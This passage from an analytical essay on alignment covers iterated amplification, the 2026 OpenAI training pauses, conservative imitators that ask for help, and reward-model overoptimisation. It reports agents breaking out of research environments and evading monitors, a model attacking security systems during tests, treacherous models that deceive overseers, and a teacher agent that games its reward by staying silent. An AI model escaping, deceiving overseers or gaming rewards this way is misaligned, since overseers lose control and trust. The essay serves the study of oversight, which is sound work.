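By 2018, Christiano was calling the scheme iterated amplification, or iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). In amplification, a person answers a question with the help of many copies of the current AI assistant. Distillation means training a new assistant to give the answers this team would give, but faster.

To decide about the house, Hugh might have one copy read the contract, another look up prices and a third consider what his sister would want. He combines their reports into a verdict. After seeing many of these verdicts, the new assistant learns to produce them in a single step. In the next round Hugh can ask broader questions, such as whether to sell the house, rent it out or move into it, because one copy can now do what used to take a team. The system still predicts approval in every round, but the overseer is now Hugh with a more capable set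 of helpers.

The parameter c matters less in this version. ALBA limits the learner directly, whereas iterated amplification relies mainly on what the learner is trained to do, since a system rewarded for matching Hugh's team gets no extra reward for surpassing it. This is a looser restraint because training can give a system abilities that its answers don't reveal. An assistant that has learned to predict a team of experts, for example, may have learned things about them that they don't know themselves.

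In 2018, Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei tested the method on small algorithmic problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network. A program that knew how to break each problem into easier ones stood in for the person. They also trained a model to predict what this stand-in would do, so that they didn't have to consult it for every training example. The system learned to solve the full problems although nobody gave it their answers. The experiment tested whether the loop can learn at all when a good way of dividing the problem is already known. It gives little evidence about questions like Hugh's, where people disagree about what the parts are.

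### What each round requires

The overseer has to be more capable than the trainee in every round, but engineers can easily raise the trainee's capability too far. Suppose that, by some measure, O₁ is 20 per cent more capable than A₁. If the engineers raise c enough to make A₂ 30 per cent more capable than A₁, the trainee A₂ is more capable than its overseer O₁. They would probably find this out only by running A₂.

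An overseer that is more capable overall can still be worse than the trainee at some tasks. For example, the overseer may know far more about property law, while the trainee is better at judging which phrases make Hugh say yes. The trainee could then mislead the overseer where the overseer is weak.

Even an overseer that is better than the trainee at everything may not know what the trainee knows. A client can cheat a more intelligent solicitor, for example, if only the client knows that the money doesn't exist. The overseer needs a way to find out what the trainee has learned, and its extra intelligence helps only if it has something to inspect. This is the same problem as in the example of the diamond and the reporter. Bootstrapping makes the problem somewhat easier because each overseer has to understand a system only slightly more capable than itself, but it still requires a solution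 that works for at least one step.

A reader who commented on Byrnes's *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) suggests rewarding the AI for explanations that a simulated overseer understands well enough to rerun the experiments. If the AI proposes research in terms the overseer doesn't understand, it would have to build up to them from concepts the overseer already has. If it can't, the overseer rejects the plan. This seems sensible for laboratory work, where rerunning an experiment can expose a false explanation. It helps less with a decision like Hugh's, because he can't repeat the sale of the house to test the explanation, so the AI would be rewarded for whatever explanation satisfied the simulated overseer.

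Some kinds of interference would also leave no time for a second opinion. If Arthur gives Hugh a misleading argument, another assistant can point out the flaw before he decides. But if Arthur takes control of the computer that records the ratings, it can enter a perfect score without convincing anyone.

The scheme also depends on capability rising smoothly with c. Engineers control c, the amount of computation, but they care about what the system can do with it. If the ability to plan a deception appears suddenly at some value of c, a small increase in computation produces a large increase in danger. Smaller steps help if there are intermediate stages at which the system deceives people clumsily and gets caught, but some abilities may have no such stage.

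It is also unclear what it means for a later agent to be as trustworthy as an earlier one. Hugh's considered approval is a reasonable standard for household matters. But the fiftieth agent might face choices unlike any a person has made, and Hugh's judgement may not define a right answer to them. Engineers could carry out every round correctly and still be unable to tell whether the last agent's answers were the ones they wanted.

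### Fifty rounds at 99 per cent

A chain of agents can go wrong even when each link looks good. Suppose each round preserves trustworthiness with probability 0.99, independently of the others, and a flaw lasts once it appears. The probability that all fifty rounds succeed is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

so the last agent has roughly a two-in-five chance of being untrustworthy. To get the chance of success up to 95 per cent, the engineers would need a failure rate of about one in a thousand per round.

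Nobody could establish such a rate by counting failures. Hugh's fifty correct predictions were consistent with an error rate of nearly 6 per cent. By the same reasoning, supporting a rate of one in a thousand would take about 3,000 rounds without a failure, and each round is a separate training project. Confidence in a round would have to come mostly from understanding why the procedure works.

For any chain of 50 rounds, the probability that all of them succeed is p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀, where each p is the probability that a round succeeds given that all the earlier ones did. If every p is 0.99, the result is 0.61, whether or not the rounds are independent. The more important assumption is that p stays at 0.99 instead of rising or falling over the rounds.

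The chance of surviving each round, given survival so far, might rise because the rounds share a method. In the extreme case, the method is either sound or broken, and a broken one fails immediately. Surviving the first round then shows that the rest are safe, so a 99 per cent chance of surviving the first round is also a 99 per cent chance of surviving all fifty. But the chance might well fall from round to round, since people can check the early agents directly and have to rely more and more on other AI systems later. A method can also have a flaw that shows up only once the agents are capable enough to exploit it. In that case, a good record in the first ten rounds is weak evidence about the fortieth.

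The table gives the chance that the fiftieth agent is trustworthy under several assumptions. The numbers are made up to show how much the assumptions matter.

| Assumption | Chance after 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| Each round succeeds with probability 0.99, and flaws are permanent | 0.61 |
| One shared cause decides every round, with a 0.99 chance that all is well | 0.99 |
| Success has probability 0.999 in the first 25 rounds and 0.97 in the last 25 | 0.46 |
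| Each round succeeds with probability 0.99, but each later round has a 1-in-5 chance of repairing a flaw | 0.95 |

In the last row, which has a steady chance of repair, the risk stops growing with the number of rounds and settles at about 5 per cent. Christiano in effect claims that repair is common when he pictures a crater, in which an agent that is roughly right asks its user for help and moves closer to the centre.

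Whether such repair is common probably depends on the flaw. If an early agent underestimates how much Hugh cares about his sister because it has seen few cases that involve her, a later agent with more data may notice, or Hugh may mention it when he talks to his team. But if the agent has learned to report what will satisfy its overseer, its successor learns from overseers built out of that agent and gets rewarded for the same habit. A more capable successor will also be better at hiding it. The chance of repair could fall towards zero in the cases where people need it most. Repairing the final agent also doesn't undo the harm that a flawed one did in the meantime.

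Taking smaller steps looks safer, but it means more of them. Suppose one leap to full capability would fail with probability 0.4. If splitting the climb into n equal steps only cuts the risk of each step in proportion, to 0.4/n, the total risk hardly changes. Smaller steps help only if the risk falls faster than the size of the step. If it falls with the square, each step has a risk of 0.4/n², and together they have a risk of about 0.4/n. Add a fixed 0.1 per cent chance that any training run goes wrong for unrelated reasons, and the total is roughly

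0.4/n + 0.001n

The total risk is lowest with twenty steps, at about 4 per cent. It would be about 8.5 per cent with five steps and nearly 6 per cent with fifty. Nobody knows the real numbers. The case for going gradually depends on the risk of each step falling faster than the step's size, and nobody knows whether it does.

### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky argued against the whole approach in "Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal", published with Christiano's replies on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2018). He doubts each single step as well as the chain of steps. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as that person, but training produces inexact imitations, and he thinks it is unclear how quickly trustworthiness is lost as they become less exact. He also worries that a system trained to have some property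 X will acquire other, unrequested properties. Checking that a plan has the features Hugh wants is much easier than checking that it has no others.

His other main doubt is whether many limited helpers can together form a more capable overseer. Suppose each helper works for one day and then forgets everything. A thousand of them may be unable to do physics that takes a person years to learn, because none of them ever understands enough of it. They might get around this by passing notes under elaborate rules, with each helper doing a small clerical step. But most of the thinking would then happen in the system of notes, so the helpers' honesty wouldn't guarantee that the system as a whole is honest.

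Christiano accepts that these are real difficulties for his proposal, but replies that other approaches to alignment face most of them too. He therefore sees them as a reason to work on the problems directly rather than switch to another approach. This is a fair defence of the research, but it doesn't justify relying on a predictor the scheme has produced, since equal doubts about the alternatives don't make that predictor more reliable.

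### Too weak to matter, or too easy to uncap

Byrnes rejects the scheme for nearly the opposite reason. He expects its products to be harmless and unimportant. In a footnote to his 2026 post, he says these systems would be too weak to play an important role either in the danger from radically superintelligent AI or in preventing it. At most, they would be part of the background, like internet search engines. He refers readers to a separate post for part of his reason, *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. People who work on a hard problem for years keep learning as they work, and Byrnes thinks a system can't pick up that ability by imitating what people do.

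The reader who suggested rewarding the AI for understandable explanations disputes this in the same comment. The commenter notes that GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model, had probably solved an open problem from FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics questions. If so, the commenter suspects that the argument that such agents can't reach superintelligence may rule out too much. The result is evidence against a low ceiling on systems that start from human data. But GPT-5.4 Pro did not come from a chain of trusted overseers, and mathematical answers are unusually easy to check, so its success is not evidence that the chain would preserve trust. The commenter allows for this, suggesting that the argument might instead show that the process can't produce an *aligned* superintelligence.

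A limit on the predictor's capability wouldn't matter much to Hugh. He needs accurate predictions about the house, and a predictor that could never invent nanotechnology could still provide them. The limit becomes a problem if the plan depends on trusted systems keeping up with more dangerous ones that other people have built.

A different commenter says briefly that if someone limits an AI's intelligence to make it safer, somebody else will copy the design and remove the limit. The remark comes in a discussion of whether the existence of good people shows that good AI is possible. It may not, since limits on human intelligence may be part of what keeps people safe. Byrnes replies that his post offers no plan for alignment, but he does not address the point about copying.

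The objection is strongest against a permanent cap. ALBA raises c as far as the technology allows, so somebody who removed the cap early would save time and the cost of oversight but would not get a more capable system. Those savings may still be enough incentive to remove it. Christiano expected developers to skimp on alignment if they couldn't have aligned versions of the AI that worked best, and expected unaligned AI to gain influence as a result. Society would then have a legal and political problem, whose difficulty would depend on how close the aligned version came to matching the best AI. A government could plausibly require careful training of everyone if it cost a tenth more, but enforcement would be very hard if it cost ten times as much or took three years longer.

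### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI held back the training of its most capable models twice in 2026. In July, agents running one of its cybersecurity evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might be dangerously good at breaking into computer systems. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, while it secured its research environments and extended its monitoring (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, and in the meantime OpenAI used smaller runs to study how the models behaved, test its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the large run restarted on 28 August, after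 new safety and security requirements were in place.

Using small runs to decide whether a large one is safe resembles raising c in steps. But OpenAI tied these limits to the state of its security and to an absolute level of capability, not to a comparison between the model and its overseer. A model can reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold, for example, by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. A model could fall short of that threshold and still be able to fool the people who rate its work, or exceed it and still be easy to supervise.

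The monitoring is closer to Christiano's idea. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or piece of a word) and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more computation. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20 per cent to the cost of running the models it monitors. It expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models, and says this will let its safeguards keep pace with capability. Like bootstrapping, the monitoring uses AI to help oversee AI, so it works only if the monitors are reliable. The announcement doesn't compare the monitors' abilities with those of the models they monitor.

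OpenAI's tests also show that a weaker model is not always safer. The company gave models the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved in the Hugging Face break-in, along with a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier and less capable model, attempted such attacks in 56 per cent of the tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. Training evidently matters a great deal, as well as capability. The result is less reassuring about Astra itself, because a more capable model might also be better at recognising a trap.

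Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had always promised to act if it felt capabilities were outstripping safety and alignment. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) contrasts this with Anthropic, which had said days earlier that its most capable models would not require a pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed. These two leading companies reached different conclusions about whether to slow down, which is the situation the commenter on copying had in mind, and a voluntary limit at one doesn't bind the other.

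The second pause came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and reinforcement learning resumed on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. They found previously unknown software flaws, escaped and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which doesn't rule out routes that take more effort.

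The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, carried out a pilot review of OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year. They found an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October.

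## Imitators that ask the person when they are unsure

Monitors and reviewers look for a system's mistakes from outside. A system could also identify the cases it is unsure about and refer them to the person it is predicting. The theory behind this approach is most developed for the *imitator*, a system trained to produce what a particular person would produce in the same situation. In the house sale, an imitator writes the reply that Hugh would have written to the buyer, instead of rating the sale. It doesn't search for the highest predicted rating, so it has no tendency to pick overrated plans.

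In *How common is imitation?*, Christiano (2016) argued that imitation was already a dominant way of training machine-learning systems, although researchers seldom called it imitation. Translation systems copied human translators, and object-recognition systems copied the people who labelled the pictures. He thought these methods might stop working on harder tasks, but he did not expect them to become dangerous.

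### Two ways to train an imitator

Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* compares two methods. In adversarial training, a second system, the distinguisher, tries to tell whether the person or the imitator produced an answer, and the imitator scores by fooling it. In the other method, called retrodiction, the imitator assigns a probability to every possible answer, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the person's real answer. A probability of 0.8 gives a score of −0.22, and a probability of 0.01 gives −4.6.

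Suppose people always solve the Sudoku puzzles they are given, but the imitator can't. A distinguisher can check a completed grid in moments, so adversarial training exposes the failure at once. Retrodiction gives the imitator a low score, but that score is hard to interpret. Hugh could word a letter to his sister in thousands of ways, so even a perfect imitator would assign a tiny probability to the letter he wrote.

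In Arbital's other example, people produce photos of cat drawings, and the imitator produces similar photos with messages hidden in them. The distinguisher can't detect the messages, so adversarial training doesn't discourage them. Retrodiction does, because any probability the imitator assigns to photos with messages leaves less for the real ones. But the penalty for a rare fault is small. An imitator that puts 1 per cent of its probability on such photos loses only about 0.01 points per case, and one that does something appalling once in 10,000 cases loses about 0.0001.

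Retrodiction may also be impractical, because a system may be able to produce human-like answers with little computation even when calculating how probable each one was would take a lot.

### The conservative imitator

Both methods leave open what the imitator should do when Hugh's past answers don't settle what he would say now. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that asks him. It starts with a list of possible models of Hugh, each with a weight, and raises the weight of those that predict his choices well. For each decision, it does the following:

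1. It ranks the models by weight and keeps a top set. A model stays in the set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designers choose.
2. It gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives it.
3. It acts with those probabilities. They usually add up to less than 1, and with the probability left over it asks Hugh to decide. It then updates the weights on his answer.

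If π(a) is the probability that model π gives to action a, the imitator takes a on its own with probability min π(a), and it asks with probability θ = 1 − Σ min π(a). Suppose two models of Hugh are in the top set:

| | Accept the offer | Decline it | Ask Hugh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | |
| Model 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Imitator | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

If model 1 is the true one, Hugh declines 30 per cent of the time when the imitator asks. The overall chance of declining is then 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.36, which is 1.2 times what it would be if Hugh made every decision. As long as the true model is in the top set, no action can be more than 1 + θ times as likely as it would be if Hugh decided, so an action he would never take has zero probability. Over 100 decisions in which θ never exceeds 0.01, a bad outcome can become at most 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7, times as likely.

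The imitator asks more when the models disagree more. Hugh's record doesn't show whether he likes whatever saves him trouble or only what is also fair to his family. If the first model gives selling the house a probability of 0.95 and the second gives it 0.05, an imitator that averaged them would sell half the time. The conservative imitator sells with probability 0.05, declines with probability 0.05 and otherwise asks.

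The main theorem covers cases where nobody knows in advance how often the imitator will ask. Let p be the probability that a bad event B happens within t decisions if Hugh makes all of them. Let n be the number of available actions and w the starting weight of the true model, and define

s = nα⁻³(24/w + 12) and x = t²s / 27p

If the imitator runs instead, the probability that B happens while the true model stays in the top set throughout is at most

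t²s / [ln x − 3 ln ln(1 + x^(1/3))]³

The true model stays in the top set with probability at least 1 − α/w. If an event would have been extremely unlikely with Hugh in charge, it is also unlikely with the imitator in charge. The theorem holds only if the world reacts to an action the same way no matter who chose it, so it would not cover a buyer who bargains harder when he knows he is dealing with a machine.

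The bound shrinks very slowly as p does. With two actions, w = 0.1, α = 0.001 and 100 decisions, it is uninformative unless Hugh's own chance of causing the event is below about one in 10⁷⁴⁰⁰⁰. The theorem therefore applies mostly to things that a person would, for practical purposes, never do.

The questions become rarer over time but need not stop. Cohen and colleagues prove that if you cube the chance of asking at each decision and add up the cubes over infinitely many decisions, the expected total is at most s. For example, the chance of asking at decision t could fall as t^(−0.4), giving about 6,600 questions in the first million decisions and a 0.4 per cent chance of asking at the millionth.

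They also ran a toy version, in which an imitator takes over from a travel agent who picks restaurants for three fussy clients. Twelve features with three possible values each describe the agent's habits, which gives 531,441 possible models. A client quits once the recommendations fit some other set of tastes 100 times better than the client's own. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked the agent about 487 times per run on average, and no client quit. Three steps in eight call for a recommendation, so it asked about once in every 25 recommendations. If all the models start with equal weight, s is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is too large to limit what can happen in 32,768 steps. The imitator did far better than the theorem guarantees. A real system might too, but the evidence for that would have to come from testing.

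### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem assumes that the true Hugh is one of the models on the list. Cohen and colleagues call this infeasible in many realistic settings, since a computer model of a person will never match the person exactly. Suppose no model on the list accounts for his sister. They might all predict that he would accept the offer, and the imitator would then sell without asking. Disagreement between models can show the imitator which questions its list leaves unsettled, but not which considerations every model omits. The designers also have to set α well below the true model's starting weight, which they don't know.

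The imitator as defined has to keep track of every model on the list, which is far beyond any computer if the list is rich. The amount of computation needed was one of the main subjects of the discussion under Cohen's *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), a post announcing the result. Christiano asked about models that predict Hugh perfectly until a decision that matters and then predict something harmful. If there are N such models and each goes wrong at a different decision, the imitator may need about N questions to eliminate them. Christiano thought it wouldn't be surprising if an accurate model of a person took 100 more bits to write down than a treacherous one. Each extra bit halves a model's starting weight, so the treacherous model would start with 2¹⁰⁰ times the weight of the accurate one.

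Cohen replied that a treacherous model has to work out the truth and also decide when to depart from it, so it should be more complicated than an honest one. Christiano disagreed, because the shortest description of a program can be another program that produces it. Cohen also expected treacherous models to strike at the same few important moments, when one question would expose them all. Christiano answered that a competent treacherous model would avoid those moments because that is when the imitator would ask. Christiano seems right on the second point, at least for models that can predict when the imitator will ask.

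Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, proposed a rule for yes-or-no decisions that requires fewer questions. The system acts only when the models that predict one answer outweigh those that predict the other by more than the total weight that harmful models could have. Otherwise, it asks the person. Christiano agreed that this settles how many questions are needed if the person always gives the same answer to the same question. He still worried about the computation needed to run many models at once, since efficient learning methods mostly find and run just one.

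The person also has to be safe in the situations the imitator reaches. A commenter on Cohen's earlier post *Just Imitate Humans?* worries that people, and therefore imitations of them, may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances. Hugh has sold only one house. If thousands of copies of him managed a city's housing, they would face temptations he has never faced, and the real Hugh might judge no better than they would when they asked him. Asking him also doesn't help if the buyer has deceived him.

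Asking itself has to be safe. The buyer may wait until Friday for an answer, but a car at a junction can't wait. Christiano was also concerned that many such systems might stop to ask at once.

### Random checks and irreversible mistakes

An imitator that asks only when it is unsure never gets corrected on the cases where it is confidently wrong. Random checks can find these cases. The imitator has to commit to an answer before a random draw decides whether the real Hugh answers too, so that it can't take more care when it expects a check. Hugh has to score the randomly checked cases separately from the ones the imitator chose to send him, because the chosen ones are harder than average and would make the imitator look worse than it is.

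Suppose the draw picks one decision in 100 for Hugh to check, and he agrees with the imitator in the first 100 checks. If the true error rate is e, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − e)¹⁰⁰. This falls to 5 per cent when e is about 0.03, so with 95 per cent confidence the error rate is below about 3 per cent. Unlike a test on fifty plans Hugh chose, random checks cover the cases the system meets in use, although they don't measure the error rate on next year's cases if those are different. But by the time Hugh has made 100 checks, the imitator has also made 9,900 unchecked decisions, and nearly 300 of those could be wrong.

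This may be acceptable for electricity suppliers, where Hugh can reverse a mistake, but not for decisions he can't reverse. If the imitator makes one ruinous decision in 10,000 on average, there is a 63 per cent chance of at least one in the first 10,000, but only a 1 per cent chance that the 100 decisions Hugh checks include one. Finding it in a later audit would not recover the house. Averages are the wrong measure here because, to prevent a single disaster, somebody has to check that particular decision before the system carries it out.

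*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) starts from the problem of errors that can't be undone. Most learning methods with mathematical guarantees try everything and make up for early errors later. But suppose one unexplored action leads to permanent high reward and another to permanent low reward. An agent can't find out which is which without risking the bad one, so no method can guarantee a good result without more assumptions or outside help.

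Plaut and colleagues study an agent that can ask a mentor to show what they would do in the current situation. The agent asks when the situation is unlike any it has met. This requires a measure of distance between situations and an assumption that what the agent learned in one carries over to others nearby. They prove that, as the number of decisions grows, both the agent's average shortfall against the mentor and the share of decisions on which it asks tend to zero. They suggest this may be the first formal proof that an agent can earn high reward and become self-sufficient in an unknown, unbounded environment without ever starting over.

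Progress can be extremely slow, though. The bound on the total shortfall grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is now the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Halving the guaranteed average shortfall takes 16 times as many decisions with one dimension, and about four million times as many with ten. The measure of distance also has to reflect what matters. Selling the house may look close to selling a car if distance is based on money and paperwork, but very far from it if distance is based on family.

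Robotics researchers use rougher tests. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes ThriftyDAgger, a method in which a robot asks for help when several trained copies of its controller disagree or when it estimates a low chance of completing the task. Thresholds on these estimates determine how often it asks, so the method is only as good as the estimates. Other methods rely on a person to take over when the robot seems to be struggling. This catches some mistakes the robot makes confidently, but only while somebody is watching.

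### Whether copying is a good aim

In *Against mimicry*, on Arbital, Christiano makes a case for imitation before rejecting it. An agent that does what its user would do seems unable to make an elaborate plan to take over the world, unless the user would. If the user isn't very good at the task, the agent can copy a user who has AI help, as in bootstrapping. The serious problem is that machines and people have different abilities.

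In his example, a person stacks blocks successfully in 95 per cent of trials, taking about three seconds, and the pile collapses in the rest. A robot can either stack the blocks in ten seconds or fail just as the person does. Always failing would match the person's behaviour in about 5 per cent of trials, while stacking slowly would never match it, because the person never stacks that slowly. By many natural measures, the robot therefore imitates the person best by failing every time.

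In a comment on *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen replied that he didn't see why a good approximation to ideal prediction would go wrong. He thought an imitator would learn every human ability it could, but granted that it could fail with too little data or a bad approximation. Scoring the imitator by the probability it assigns to what the person actually did removes the reward for failing every time. But it doesn't favour slow stacking either, because a robot that can't stack in three seconds assigns probability zero to what the person did in 95 per cent of trials, and so gets the worst possible score whatever else it does.

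The problem is less obvious with text, since a machine can type anything Hugh can, but it returns when the machine can't match his thinking. If the imitator can't follow a difficult contract, it may imitate Hugh most convincingly by responding as he would on a day when he hadn't read it.

Christiano preferred to fall back on maximising some score, such as a rater's judgement of how well the action reproduces what the person was trying to do. That brings back the search for overrated actions. In *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) study learners that can't copy an expert everywhere. Such a learner will make some mistakes, and it has to interact with its environment to find out which ones are serious. They prove that it helps to train the learner in situations it can reach by acting as well as its abilities allow, as well as in those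 the expert reaches. The expert's route may require skills the learner lacks. This partly answers the block problem, but it requires practice, and Hugh can't let a learner practise on his mother's house.

Cohen proposed recording a group of people in a house with a computer, training a system to copy what they type, and running many fast copies of it, perhaps enough to prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI. A commenter objected that dangerous AI would probably come first, because a system trained to achieve goals can use a rough model of people where that is enough, while a safe imitation has to get their values right and may also waste effort on their quirks. Cohen conceded part of this for tasks such as chess and driving, but thought that taking over the world would require an accurate model of how people reason about strategy.

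David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, raised another objection. An imitator has to learn that people plan, and unlimited planning may be simpler to learn than the limited planning people do. Cohen answered that the data would rule out unlimited planning at once, since no recorded person behaves that way. Krueger called this a very good argument but said that neural networks don't weigh hypotheses so neatly. One might suddenly learn to plan and only later learn the human limits, which would leave a dangerous period in between.

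Cohen and Hutter (2025) extended the defence in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity and very few would accept human extinction, so an imitator that brought about both would be a very poor imitator. They also answer six objections. One is that a planning component inside the imitator might behave well during training to survive and pursue its own goals later. Cohen and Hutter reply that the only useful thing such a component could do during training is pass on the output of the part that really imitates people. A fixed instruction would do this equally well, so training would tend to gradually remove the component. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive and that it depends on how engineers build the network.

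Their case is fairly persuasive for systems that are trained only to imitate and that imitate well. But it is about extinction, and an imitator that poses no risk of extinction could still sell Hugh's house against his wishes.

### Using an imitator to restrain an optimiser

Developers seldom stop at imitation. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual next step for language models, which is to train them for reward while penalising them for straying too far from a *base model* that only predicts text. The standard measure of straying is the KL divergence. Roughly, a limit of 10 on this measure lets the trained system always behave in a way that the base model would in only one of about 22,000 (e¹⁰) conversations.

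That is less strict than it sounds, because a good predictor in an unfamiliar situation has to give some probability to many things a person would never do. It lacks the evidence to exclude them, and it should be especially slow to exclude simple ones. A system that optimizes for reward can pick one of these and stick to it. In theory, it could wait for some simple event that has never happened before and then switch to nearly any simple plan, however trustworthy the people in the training data were.

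Cohen and colleagues tested part of this with Mixtral, an open language model that newer models have since overtaken. An agent played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum. The agent learned to say nothing so that the student would say nothing back. The first few silences used most of its allowance, and further silence used almost none. Real teachers surely behave like this in fewer than one conversation in 22,000. Another language model compared transcripts and preferred the base model's teacher to that of an agent with an allowance of 20 in about 89 per cent of cases.

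In theory, the conservative imitator would remove this loophole. If the true person is in its top set, it never gives an action more probability than the person does, so a system kept close to it is at least as close to the person. The restrained system would then sometimes have to stop and ask for help. Cohen and colleagues could not test this because nobody knew how to build a practical approximation of the imitator. They suggest that a group of separately trained models might be a step towards one. However, where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to rely on such a group without a strong argument that it covers every plausible account of the person.

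## Reward models, the approval predictors in use today

Training a language model for reward can require scoring millions of answers, too many for people to score by hand. Developers usually rely on a *reward model*, a network trained on human ratings or comparisons to predict which outputs people prefer. Hugh's adviser is imaginary, but reward models helped train ChatGPT and similar assistants.

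### From comparisons to a score

Suppose a system drafts two letters from Hugh to his sister, and he picks the one he prefers. The reward model gives each draft a score, r, and turns the two scores into a probability that he prefers draft A to draft B:

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) calls it the canonical formulation. The prediction depends only on the gap between the scores. Equal scores give a prediction of 50 per cent, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a lead of 3 gives 95 per cent.

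Training adjusts the network so that the choices people made come out as probable as possible. Each recorded choice adds a loss of

log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))

The loss is 0.05 if the draft Hugh chose scored 3 points higher than the other draft. If it scored 3 points lower, the loss is 3.05, and training pushes the two scores towards the right order.

The resulting score measures how reliably people prefer one output to another, not how much better that output is. If 95 raters in 100 prefer the letter with the tidier layout, that letter scores about 3 higher. If 95 in 100 preferred a letter that doesn't insult Hugh's sister to one that does, the gap would be the same. The 0-or-1 ratings in Christiano's bridge example had the same defect.

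Developers use the finished reward model in two main ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, a language model writes n answers and the user gets the one the reward model scores highest. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the language model more likely to write answers like those that scored high.

Neither is quite what Christiano proposed for Arthur, which predicts Hugh's considered rating before it acts. A reward model usually rates a finished answer, and it predicts the choice of a rater who had only the time and information that the labelling job allowed. Best-of-n at least consults the predictor on every occasion, as Arthur does. After RLHF, the language model can run without the reward model, and it keeps whatever habits the scores encouraged. (MONA also uses approval as a training reward,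 but for single steps rather than finished answers.)

### What a search does to a good predictor

Both methods search for high scores, and searching can make a rare error common. Suppose Hugh's system draws up plans for the house and carries out the one with the highest predicted rating. The quality of ordinary plans follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The predictor rates 999 plans in 1,000 exactly right. In the remaining one, a buyer with no money promises a fortune. The predictor rates that plan 10, but its true quality is −5.

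| Plans considered | Chance of choosing a fraudulent plan | Average predicted rating | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 7.5 | −2.0 |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 10.0 | −5.0 |

The predictor is the same in every row. A little searching helps, because the best of ten honest plans is better than one picked at random. Beyond a hundred or so plans, the search mostly finds frauds, while the predicted rating keeps improving. Hugh would not learn of the problem from the ratings, and he could easily miss it in an accuracy test, because a random sample of 1,000 plans has a 37 per cent chance of containing no fraud. The *selection effect* is the tendency of a search for the highest predicted rating to find overrated actions.

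Ordinary noise produces a milder version. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a predictor whose rating equals the true quality plus an independent error. If both follow bell curves, the share of a predicted advantage that is real is

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

When the errors vary as much as the quality does, half of any predicted advantage is real. The top-rated of 10,000 plans would then look about 5.4 better than average but really be about 2.7 better, which is still better than the top-rated of 1,000. Noise of this kind makes the winner look better than it is, but it doesn't make further search harmful.

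Further search does harm when the errors are large and rare, as in the table, or when they grow as the search moves away from the training cases. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers were always better. The model may learn that longer answers are better at any length. Optimisation then produces answers far longer than anybody wants, which Gao and colleagues had seen in other experiments.

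### The 2022 experiments

Measuring this with real people would have taken a huge number of ratings, because somebody has to judge the true quality of the outputs at every stage of the search. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI therefore replaced people with a large reward model, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as correct by definition. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on 90,000 of them, and kept the rest for testing. The gold model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. The researchers then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the gold scores.

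They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, the same measure of straying from the original model that Cohen and colleagues discussed. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n. Its square root, d, works as a kind of distance. Taking the best of 10 answers gives a d of about 1.2, the best of 1,000 gives 2.4, and the best of 60,000 gives 3.2. The gain in gold score followed the curve

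R(d) = d(a − bd)

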